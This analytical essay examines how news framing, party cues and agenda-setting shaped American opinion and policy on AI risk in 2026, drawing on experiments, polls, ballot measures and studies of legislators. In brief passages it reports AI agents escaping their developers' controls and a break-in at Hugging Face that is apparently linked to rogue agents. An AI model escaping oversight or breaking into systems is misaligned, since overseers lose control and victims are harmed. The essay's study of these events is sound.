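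Several differences could explain why Zhou found backfire and Tohidi and colleagues did not. Zhou's arguments asked for action, while many of the news articles mainly reported facts. Zhou selected people by party, while Tohidi and colleagues selected them by their views on climate change. The political setting had also changed by the time of the later study. But the megastudy, the largest of these experiments, also found little difference between the parties, so backfire is probably an exception that depends on the message and on how committed the reader already is. People who explain AI risk to a doubtful audience should worry more about having hardly any effect than about making things worse.

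### Competition and the passage of time

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to rival frames in two local disputes. One was over a plan to limit urban growth, which could protect open space but make housing more expensive. The other was over whether an extremist group could hold a rally, which raised questions of free speech and public safety.

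They varied which arguments people read, how often, and whether people also read opposing arguments. They had first asked separate groups to judge how persuasive each argument was, so they could compare strong arguments with weak ones. Strength mattered more than repetition. Reading a weak argument twice had little effect, and strong arguments for both sides tended to cancel each other out when they appeared together. A weak argument could even help the other side when it appeared next to a strong one.

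These results are circular because a strong argument is simply one that people have already found persuasive, so we can't use the experiments to predict what will make an argument about AI strong. Engagious's participants found warnings of catastrophe more plausible once the script described the Hugging Face break-in. This is only a clue, but if the pattern is general, describing one real incident would strengthen the extinction frame more than repeating "AI could kill us all".

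Rival messages are a particular problem when one of them denies climate change. American researchers paired four promising arguments for climate action (economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship and public health) with a message denying that humans cause climate change. The four arguments had little or no effect on beliefs. The denial message lowered belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives.

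In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman again found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people were influenced mainly by the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning about AI raises a reader's worry by 0.3 standard deviations, the effect halves each week, and a rebuttal lowers worry by 0.3 standard deviations.

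- If both arrive on the same day, the reader ends up where she started.
- If the rebuttal comes two weeks later, only 0.3 × ¼ ≈ 0.08 of the warning's effect is left. She ends up about 0.22 below where she started.
- If the rebuttal comes first and the warning two weeks later, she ends up about 0.22 above.

She has read the same two messages each time. A pollster who interviewed her only once might conclude that one was much more powerful than the other.

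Chong and Druckman found an exception among people who think carefully about a message when they first receive it. These people held more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message. This helps reconcile the findings on decay with the motivated reasoning that Druckman and Bolsen found in their experiments on genetically modified food. The first frame probably has a lasting advantage with people who form a firm view, and the latest frame has the advantage with everyone else.

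The September coverage mostly presented the two sides close together. People who followed the news that week heard Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and President Trump's dismissal within days of each other, and those who saw only Monday evening's newscast heard both within a minute. Frames heard this close together would probably offset each other, at least partly. The experiments are less informative about the following months, when people kept hearing both.

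*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 political framing experiments. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but a negligible effect on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where frames competed.

The average covers experiments on many subjects and several types of framing, so it does not predict the effect of a particular headline about AI. It is also well above what the climate megastudy found, as one would expect if frames matter less on subjects people have argued about for years. The gap between attitudes and behaviour also appears in the AI experiments, including the petition test by Battiston and colleagues.

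### Following the leaders

If a new argument changes so little, something else must have produced the party gap on climate change. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people do not work through complicated issues themselves but take their views from political and media elites, especially leaders they already support. A party cue can be as short as a single sentence, because supporters only need to learn which side their party is on.

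*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper about opinion on immigration, summarises when such cues should work best. People follow them more when the leader seems to share their beliefs, when the issue is complex, and when they know little about politics. Citizens also often reject experts' views when leaders they favour challenge them. This fits AI, which is complex and unfamiliar to most voters. But the paper quotes Gilens and Murakawa's warning that it is unclear how far people use cues in place of knowledge.

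Zhou's results seem to conflict with this, since the Republicans who resisted climate arguments most were those most interested in politics. The two findings may be compatible. People who know little are easy to lead but often don't hear what party leaders have said, while those who follow politics hear these cues and know what their side is supposed to think.

Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle (2017) traced American concern about climate change from 2001 to 2013. They found that media coverage influenced concern but itself depended heavily on what political leaders did and said. If so, newspapers are partly a channel through which politicians influence the public, and researchers who look only at news and opinion will overestimate journalists' influence.

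In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that American climate coverage featured messages from Democratic politicians far more often than messages from Republicans. They argue that many Republican voters became sceptical in reaction to the Democrats, and not only by following their own leaders. By this reasoning, a warning about AI could lose Republican support if prominent Democrats adopted it, even if no Republican leader attacked it.

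Politicians may follow their voters, and a hard-fought election can change leaders' statements, news coverage and public opinion at once. A time series can show which of the three changed first, but unlike an experiment, it cannot rule out that something else changed them all.

The history of opinion on the Green New Deal, a set of American climate policies, suggests that party cues may shift support. Conservatives and liberals both supported it at first (Rode and Ditto, 2021). Conservatives then came to oppose it, especially those who used conservative media, while liberals grew more supportive. The policies had not changed, but people had learned which party backed them. Opponents had also made new arguments against the policies, however, so party loyalty may not be the only reason opinion changed.

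Experiments can separate the two more cleanly. Lyons and Hasell (2024), described in SciComm Bites' *Americans Want Climate Policy*, told Republicans that more than half of their fellow Republicans supported climate policy. This raised the readers' own support, but only briefly. The cue came from ordinary party members, and a message from a leader might have a larger effect.

### Has AI become a party issue?

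When Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax on 14 September 2026, he gave Republicans the kind of cue Zaller described. If party cues affect opinion on AI as they seem to have affected opinion on climate change, Republican concern should have fallen afterwards, or at least risen more slowly than Democratic concern.

In December 2025, AI did not look like a left-right issue. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people that month in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. Those who saw AI as risky were more supportive, but political ideology made no difference. When asked to choose between pairs of invented proposals, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first than one that put innovation first,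 regardless of their left-right ideology.

Those results pool seven countries, and "left" and "right" mean different things in China and the United States. The 2,012 Americans could have been politically divided without changing the overall result much. The question was also general, so someone could agree that "AI requires regulation" and still oppose every bill that would provide it. Republican local officials in the United States were already less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic ones when surveyed in 2022 and 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

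Four days after Trump's remark, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll in which most Americans still worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow the technology down but not stop it.

The best figures by party come from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Fortune reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. That gap of roughly 25 points is close to the climate gap in 2008, although the questions differ.

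About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm. So the parties disagreed more about the speed of development, and the costs of slowing it, than about the need for control. A Republican who wants AI under human control but fears falling behind China holds the position that Trump and other opponents of a slowdown had taken, but may have held it before they stated it.

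The two surveys can't establish that Trump caused the 25-point gap. The December survey asked different questions and did not report Americans' answers by party, so the results can't be compared to show a trend. The gap found in October could have existed before Trump's remark. It could also have widened because Democrats became more worried, since Merkley and Stecula's argument applies equally to Democrats who hear a president they dislike dismiss a warning.

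Other results from the October poll suggest that AI was not yet identified with either party. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling it, a share too large to consist only of Democrats. Half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast more than three weeks after their party's leader had mocked fears about it.

Republicans had also heard mixed signals. Elon Musk, who had supported Trump's 2024 campaign, had sided with Amodei, and Trump later softened his tone. Party cues help voters because they are simple, but a leader who changes position gives them less to follow. The partisan split on climate took years of fairly consistent signals to form. If Republican leaders settle on one line about AI and repeat it, the October figures could quickly become outdated, as early figures on support for the Green New Deal did.

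An experiment would be the best way to find out how much of this comes from party cues. The AI experiments so far have mostly varied the message's content. Battiston and colleagues attributed theirs to an invented politician, who therefore had no loyal followers. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, used a design that would suit AI well. They gave 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security, and attributed each version to one of four sources.

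For AI, researchers could write one article that warns of lost control and another that warns of lost jobs, then attribute each at random to a Republican leader, a Democratic leader or a scientist. They could measure the frame's effect by comparing the two articles, averaged over the speakers, and the cue's effect by comparing the speakers, averaged over the articles. The two effects can't be separated in this way for Trump's post, because it combined a party leader's signal with a frame that presented the warnings as a conspiracy.

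The researchers would need to report Democrats and Republicans separately, since a cue that raises worry in one party and lowers it in the other could average out to nothing, as the farmers' story did. They should also ask the same people again a few weeks later, because a frame that fades within weeks might look as strong on the first day as a cue that supporters keep hearing until the next election.

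## From public concern to public priority

A news frame or a party cue can change what people think about AI without changing how much it matters to them compared with rent, health care or a war. Early agenda-setting studies could not show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or followed them, so researchers had to run experiments that changed the news people saw.

### Experiments that changed the news

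Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder ran an experiment in the winter of 1980–81, which they reported in their 1982 paper on the "not-so-minimal" consequences of television news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to come in on six consecutive days. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day, watched a recording of the previous evening's network news on each of the next four, and answered the same questions again on the sixth. The researchers had edited the recordings so that one group saw added stories about weaknesses in America's defences and the other saw no defence stories.

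Participants rated the importance of eight national problems. Defence rose from sixth place to second among those who had watched the defence stories, but hardly moved in the other group. In a second experiment, three groups saw extra stories about defence, pollution or inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second among those who watched the pollution stories. Inflation did not move, because almost everyone had already rated it near the top of the scale.

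In their 1987 book *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder also varied the number of energy stories participants saw. Among those who saw none, 24% named energy as one of the country's three most important problems, compared with 50% of those who saw three stories and 65% of those who saw six.

The conditions favoured large effects. The first two experiments had only 72 participants in total, who were paid to watch whole newscasts and gave their final answers a day after the last newscast. Naming a problem among the top three is also easier than ranking it first.

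Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) tested the idea outside the laboratory in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 American news outlets, most of them small, that agreed to randomize when certain articles ran. For each of 35 experiments, the researchers chose a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and two consecutive weeks in which they expected no unusual news about it. Between two and five outlets prepared articles on a subject in that area. A coin toss decided which week the articles ran, and the other week served as the comparison.

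Over the week of publication, the articles produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the policy area, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts. This implies about 21,000 posts on a normal day, so the week's total was roughly 9% above normal, a large increase for a handful of small outlets. Opinion in the posts also shifted about two percentage points towards the articles' position.

Newspapers write more about immigration when something happens at the border, so in ordinary comparisons of coverage and opinion, people may be responding to the event and not to the articles. The coin toss deals with this problem because, when chance picks the week, events are as likely to fall in one week as in the other. But King and his co-authors measured what people on Twitter talked about, and someone may post about a subject for a day without coming to think it more important than the cost of living.

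### How attention rises and falls

Public attention to a problem can change a great deal while the problem itself stays much the same. The economist Anthony Downs described the usual course in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, and called it the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions may be very bad and experts may be alarmed, but most people have not noticed.
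2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event brings the problem to public notice, and people are confident that society can solve it.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that some groups would have to give up things they value.
4. **Decline.** Some people lose heart, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over the news.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention, with occasional returns. Agencies and laws that date from the second stage often go on working.

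Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it did not hurt most people much, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since most people have not lost work to it and many users and investors gain from it. It meets the third less well, because each new model or break-in can renew the drama.

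Downs's cycle describes how attention to some American problems rose and fell, but it can't predict how long a stage will last. Attention to AI's dangers had apparently already risen and fallen once. In Couaran, Pathania and Nair's count of governance articles, the "risk and safety" frame peaked in October 2023 and had fallen to a small fraction of that level by June 2026. The wave of attention in September 2026 could be one of the occasional returns of interest that Downs expected, or a second, larger discovery stage.

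### What the September polls can show

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults from 17 to 20 September, soon after the coverage began and less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March.

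Three points is too small a rise to show that opinion had changed. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the two is:

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

Each term under the square root measures how much chance affects one poll, and multiplying the root by 1.96 gives a margin that covers 95% of chance differences. The true change could therefore range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not moved at all, two polls of this size would differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. The real margin is probably a little wider, because the formula assumes a simple random sample and online pollsters weight responses to match the population.

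The poll also does not rule out an effect from the coverage. If only people who followed the news changed their minds, a true overall rise of 3 points would mean a net shift of about 4 in every 100 of them, and a 7-point rise about 10 in every 100. Ipsos would have needed roughly 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point rise.

A Quinnipiac University poll allows a comparison over a longer period. Of the 1,202 adults it interviewed from 24 to 27 September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Those shares had hardly changed since March, despite the Hugging Face break-in and the September wave of news stories. The September stories were not about daily life, however, and the unchanged answer fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines have little effect on people's views of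 present harms.

On the question closer to the news, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. With only one reading, it is unclear whether concern was higher than in August. Even after two weeks of stories about rogue agents, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

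Support for rules was higher than concern about any particular danger:

- In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.
- In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.
- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad one. Given a choice, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries, and 23% chose the lead.
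- In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow.

The CBS News poll of 18 September likewise found more pessimism than optimism, with worry about jobs alongside hope for scientific advances. These answers probably belong in Downs's second stage. People accept slower development in principle, but no one has yet told them what they would have to give up for it.

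Much of this support existed before the September coverage. Battiston and colleagues found majority support for government intervention in late 2024, and Engagious found wide support for specific measures in July 2026. Coverage can't do much to raise a share that is already close to its maximum, as Iyengar and colleagues found with inflation.

Even a clear jump in September would not have shown whether the events or the coverage caused it. News organisations reported the resignation, the executives' call for a slowdown and the president's reply to the whole country, so no group of Americans knew about the events without being exposed to the coverage. Comparing the 69% who followed the news with everyone else would not help much, because people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to follow it.

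The effects of events and of their news coverage are hard to separate, even in principle. Almost nobody could have learned of Coxon's resignation except through the news, and much of the September story consisted of statements people made to get coverage. But the amount of coverage an event receives can vary, and G. Ray Funkhouser used this variation in the 1973 study that produced the +0.78 correlation between news-magazine coverage and Americans' answers about the most important problem. He found that coverage of Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots in the 1960s peaked a year or more before the events did, which suggests that the public was responding partly to the coverage. A similar comparison for AI would need an independent yearly measure of how dangerous AI is, and experts do not agree on one.

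### Where AI ranked before the election

The economy led voters' priorities before the midterm elections of 3 November. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,917 registered voters, conducted between 28 September and 4 October, in which 84% called the economy very important to their vote. The other issues with reported majorities were the future of democracy, health care, education, immigration and foreign policy. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) ranks the economy, health care and the war in Iran highest.

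AI's rank among the public's priorities depended on the question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the figures from an AP-NORC question and a Gallup question about how people would vote. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports what the same AP-NORC respondents wanted from the next Congress. Two other polls let people answer in their own words: a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* series, which has no separate row for AI, so the nearest category is technology. The last figure in the table comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure in a webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

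| Question, in paraphrase | Who asked, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is this one of the most important issues in your vote? | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Economy 85%, cost of living 84%, health care 69%, Iran war 64%, AI 35% |
| Should this be a high priority for the next Congress? | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Cost of living about 80%, ending the Iran war about 70%, new laws on AI about 40% |
| Is this extremely important to your vote for Congress? | Gallup, 1–19 October | Iran 47%, data-centre construction 30% |
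| Which issue do you most want candidates to discuss? | Pew, 6–12 July | Government ethics and reform 9%, immigration 7%, AI below 4% |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, monthly, March to September | Technology 1% or less |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, after the election | AI 1%, last on the list |

When people could call any number of issues important, between 30% and 40% included AI or data centres. When they had to name an issue unprompted or say what had decided their vote, almost nobody mentioned either. Voters can consider AI one of many important issues and still vote based on something else, such as the price of petrol.

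In the AP-NORC survey, AI ranked well below the economy but compared better with other issues. About as many voters wanted Congress to make AI laws a high priority as wanted it to make investigating the Trump administration one, though that investigation was a central theme of the campaign. Fewer gave high priority to ending military aid to Israel or supporting Trump's agenda.

Cygnal's 1% should carry less weight than the published polls, because it was made public in a webinar remark and the result of such a question depends on which other issues are listed. But Gallup reached about the same figure by a different method. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staffers, only 6% thought AI and data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

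Voters had views on AI policy even though few treated it as a priority. Buchanan also said that when Cygnal, a Republican firm, asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a progressive pollster's survey of 3,000 midterm voters, found that they preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin. Pollsters can word positions to favour their own side, but both firms found voters who wanted AI companies kept in check, although Cygnal found that hardly any had based their vote on AI.

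### The data-centre votes

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run their models. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres, such as four proposals to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industry. Opponents won whether they needed a "yes" or a "no", so a habit of approving or rejecting whatever is on the ballot can't explain the result. They lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review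 requirement that also covered other kinds of development.

The contests are not a representative sample of the country. Ohio held 21 of the 41 and Illinois held seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Towns usually vote on a data centre because residents are already arguing about one. Nine of the measures were also non-binding, so voters could express disapproval without committing their towns to act.

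National polls nevertheless suggest that the feeling was widespread. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who backed data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such officials and 14% liked them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke in the same webinar as Buchanan, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas had voted on the measures.

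These results show support for a policy, not that AI had become a priority for voters. A resident of Piqua, Ohio, could vote to ban data centres and, on the same ballot, choose a senator for his views on prices, without ranking the two issues. The measures do show that data centres were a priority for the people who organised them, a much smaller group.

The votes also show little about the extinction frame. Trapnell lists the voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. These are all present harms, and residents have fought warehouses and power stations for similar reasons. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When moderators explained that the buildings run services such as Netflix, some participants answered that those already worked well enough. Persily thought that wider anxiety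 about AI, increased by executives' warnings about job losses, also affected how people saw the buildings. The size of that effect is unknown.

The timing also makes the September coverage an unlikely cause. Voters had decided six local measures on data centres before 3 November and favoured limits in all six. Organisers usually have to qualify a measure well ahead of an election, so most of the November contests were probably under way before anyone at Anthropic resigned.

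### Why concern did not become a priority

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose that 1% of people would name AI as the country's most important problem, and that a month of coverage raises everyone's concern by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a news frame. If concern follows a normal curve, the share above that threshold rises to about 1.7%. In a poll of 1,000 people, 17 would name AI where 10 did before, and chance alone could produce that difference. Gallup's question works well for measuring which issues dominate public attention, but it is poorly suited to detecting a modest rise in concern about other issues.

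The next possible explanation is competition from other news, which fits the polls well. The war in Iran had begun by March, and Americans were growing gloomier about prices, particularly for petrol and energy. People notice prices every time they fill the car, but they hear warnings about rogue agents only through the news and can forget them when the stories stop. This explanation is hard to test with Gallup's figures because they run from March to September, and the war was under way for practically all of that time. If AI stays at 1% once concern about prices and the war has receded, competition was not the main reason.

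The coverage may also have been too brief. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the election, which was long enough for coverage to have an effect, since the New Haven viewers changed their rankings in less than a week. But Iyengar and his colleagues showed their viewers a steady supply of stories, whereas AI shared the autumn news with a war and an election campaign. Chong and Druckman's work on competing frames also suggests that a strong effect in mid-September could have faded by November. Gallup's latest figures can't settle the question because they come from a September survey that began a week before Coxon resigned.

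Some voters may have cared about AI but had no way to show it through their choice of party. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI, according to the Pew Research Center, and in October few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. An issue can't decide a vote if the candidates seem to offer the same policies on it, or none. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the webinar that he did not think there were robust policy answers yet to workers' fears about AI. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors, supported candidates of both parties, which would not have made the choice clearer.

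In Ohio's Senate race, by contrast, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his campaign, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. The issue clearly separated him from his opponent, and in an earlier Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction. But Democrats did well across the country that day, so he might have won without the issue.

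A lack of difference between the parties, or of anything on the ballot to act on, could explain why AI did not drive votes, as Cygnal found. Neither can explain Gallup's result, because people can name a problem without knowing which party would solve it or having a way to vote on it. The lack of a ballot option may still help explain why data centres roused voters more than rogue AI did. Kim Witte's model of fear predicts that people will put a danger aside if they see no useful response. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. By contrast, a voter in Conneaut, Ohio, who worried about electricity could vote to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

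## How frames reach policymakers

Hardly anyone chose a candidate because of AI in November 2026, but lawmakers had worked on it all year. In March, state legislators were introducing thousands of AI bills, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Coverage may therefore influence policy even when AI doesn't decide people's votes.

### Three routes from news to policy

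Suppose a state senator sponsors a bill on AI agents a few months after the Hugging Face break-in. News could have contributed in any of three ways.

- **Direct reaction.** She read about the break-in, it alarmed her, and she asked her staff what the state could do.
- **Perceived opinion.** The story did not alarm her, but she assumes that it alarmed her voters and wants them to see her acting.
- **Supplied frames.** A campaign group drafted the bill in the spring. After the break-in, the group sent it to her again with the story at the top. She held a press conference, and newspapers then reported on the threat of rogue agents.

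News coverage and a bill can appear at about the same time because a senator reacts directly to the coverage, because she treats it as a sign of public opinion, or because a campaign group supplied the frame to both journalists and legislators. Counting articles and bills can't show which of these happened, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to change policy through the news. A senator who reacts directly might respond to a story that none of her voters saw, while one who is guessing at public opinion might respond to a story she thinks is false. If a campaign group supplied the frame, the bill might have been introduced without any coverage.

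*Bottom Up?* (2026), by Andreu Casas and colleagues, uses more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 to study how state legislators choose their subjects. The researchers collected messages from state legislators, members of Congress, news outlets and the public, trained software to label the subject of each, and examined which groups' choice of subjects the legislators followed. Legislators responded consistently to members of Congress and to people in their own states, especially committed partisans who follow state politics closely. Regional news outlets had a moderate influence. The researchers' own summary, CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), reports that national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial influence, and neither did Presidents Trump and Biden.

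If AI follows the same pattern, a doomsday warning on NBC mostly reaches state legislators through constituents or members of Congress who have taken it up. But the study measured what legislators posted about, which takes little effort, not the bills they worked on. An older study of tobacco and vaccines, *Public Health and Agenda Setting* (2014), also found that national attention prompted attention in the states between 1990 and 2010, though governors and neighbouring states had a larger effect.

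Evidence that lawmakers and their sources supply the frames comes mainly from news reports. Axios described a private group chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share and adapt bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. Political groups funded to promote lighter regulation, meanwhile, were spending record sums against state candidates who favoured tougher rules. Neither the chat nor the spending depends on current news coverage.

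Campaign groups also bring AI bills to Republican states, and their opponents frame those bills by who is behind them. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* discusses two such groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and notes that the latter does not disclose its donors and that its head spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the organisation of the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. Both groups say they work with both parties. This frame resembles the marketing frame, but the suspected motive is political, not commercial. It gives Republican legislators who accept it a reason to reject a bill regardless of its contents.

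Lawmakers also get information in person. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controls, LawAI, a legal research organisation, helped hold an event where a member of Congress gave the keynote. A manager from Hugging Face, which had suffered a break-in, gave the technical presentation, so the congressman could learn about the break-in from the company itself. Personal briefings may work well. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, published *policymakers follow informed expertise*, which includes an interview with Adam Zelizer, who briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on four real bills each, chosen at random from 16. The center presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

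### An experiment on 7,300 legislative offices

The best direct test of AI frames on lawmakers predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, each pairing one of three kinds of content with one of two frames.

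The content was one of the following:

- **A story**, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- **Expert information**, which was more neutral and came with fact sheets.
- **Background on the think tank** and a link to its website. This was the control.

One frame emphasised technological and economic competition, and the other emphasised the ethical and social effects of AI. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

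*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. This surprised them because governments spend heavily on technical expertise for legislators, on the theory that subjects like AI require it. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

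These are relative increases, which can seem larger than the absolute changes. If 10% of offices had responded to the control email, 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to stories.

A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. It shows that somebody in the office, perhaps an aide, wanted to know more, and a legislator who opposes AI rules might click to find out what supporters of the rules are planning. An email differs from news because it is addressed to the legislator, asks for a specific response and has no rival message beside it. The experiment is therefore a better test of how legislators respond to campaign groups than of how they react to headlines.

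Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, perhaps because the subject was new to them. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the lawmakers with the least access to information were harder to inform. AI can have been new to few legislators by late 2026, so the same emails might now get less engagement.

A story that attracts a legislator's interest may still fail to win support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators in late 2019, measuring their support for the policy, beliefs about its advantages and drawbacks, and willingness to promote it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, some stories challenged or even reduced legislators' support.

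The same team had found that a story built around fairness increased support for childcare policies among the general public, including people who were least sympathetic at first. Legislators may have responded differently because they have to consider what a programme costs and what they would give up to pay for it, while members of the public can respond to the family in the story without weighing those things. However, childcare is a long-running dispute with settled sides, and AI was not in 2021. The two legislator studies also measured different things, so both could be right. A vivid case of harm from AI might get a senator to open the email without increasing support for the bill, and might even reduce it.

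### Whether Congress took up the public's frames

Congress may pay attention to AI when the public does but ignore what the public says about it. Schiff (2024) tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, which presented AI as a source of economic growth; ethics, which covered issues such as bias, rights and safety; and competition, which presented a contest with China.

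He then estimated how much the weekly number of tweets from Congress rose when the public or the *Times* produced one standard deviation more than usual. *P* values are in brackets.

| Subject | Change in Congress's tweets when the public posts more | Change when the *Times* publishes more |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% (0.003) | +13.1% (0.02) |
| Innovation frame | +20.2% (0.015) | +18.0% (0.012) |
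| Ethics frame | +13.1% (0.15) | +13.6% (0.08) |
| Competition frame | +3.7% (0.73) | +3.7% (0.74) |

Congress had almost no effect on the public, about 2%. Schiff concludes that the public leads lawmakers' attention to AI, but only when people discuss AI in general or as an economic issue.

The evidence that the public influenced Congress's use of only the innovation frame is weak. The *P* values imply likely ranges of about −5% to +31% for the ethics frame and about 4% to 36% for the innovation frame. These ranges overlap so much that the public may have had the same influence on both. The evidence is clearer for the competition frame, whose estimates are close to zero. Members of Congress mentioned competition in almost none of their AI tweets at the start of 2017 and about a quarter by the end of 2019, and public posts did not predict the increase. Members may have got the frame from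 defence and foreign-policy specialists.

The ethics frame grew even faster in Congress, from almost nothing to about half of lawmakers' AI tweets, while its share of public posts rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. In the *Times* it rose from about 70% of articles to more than 90%. The trend in Congress was therefore closer to the newspaper's than to the public's. Lawmakers may have been reacting directly to the news, or academics and campaigners may have been supplying the same frame to both lawmakers and the newspaper. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), an earlier work by the same author, concluded that experts mainly drove the early American AI agenda.

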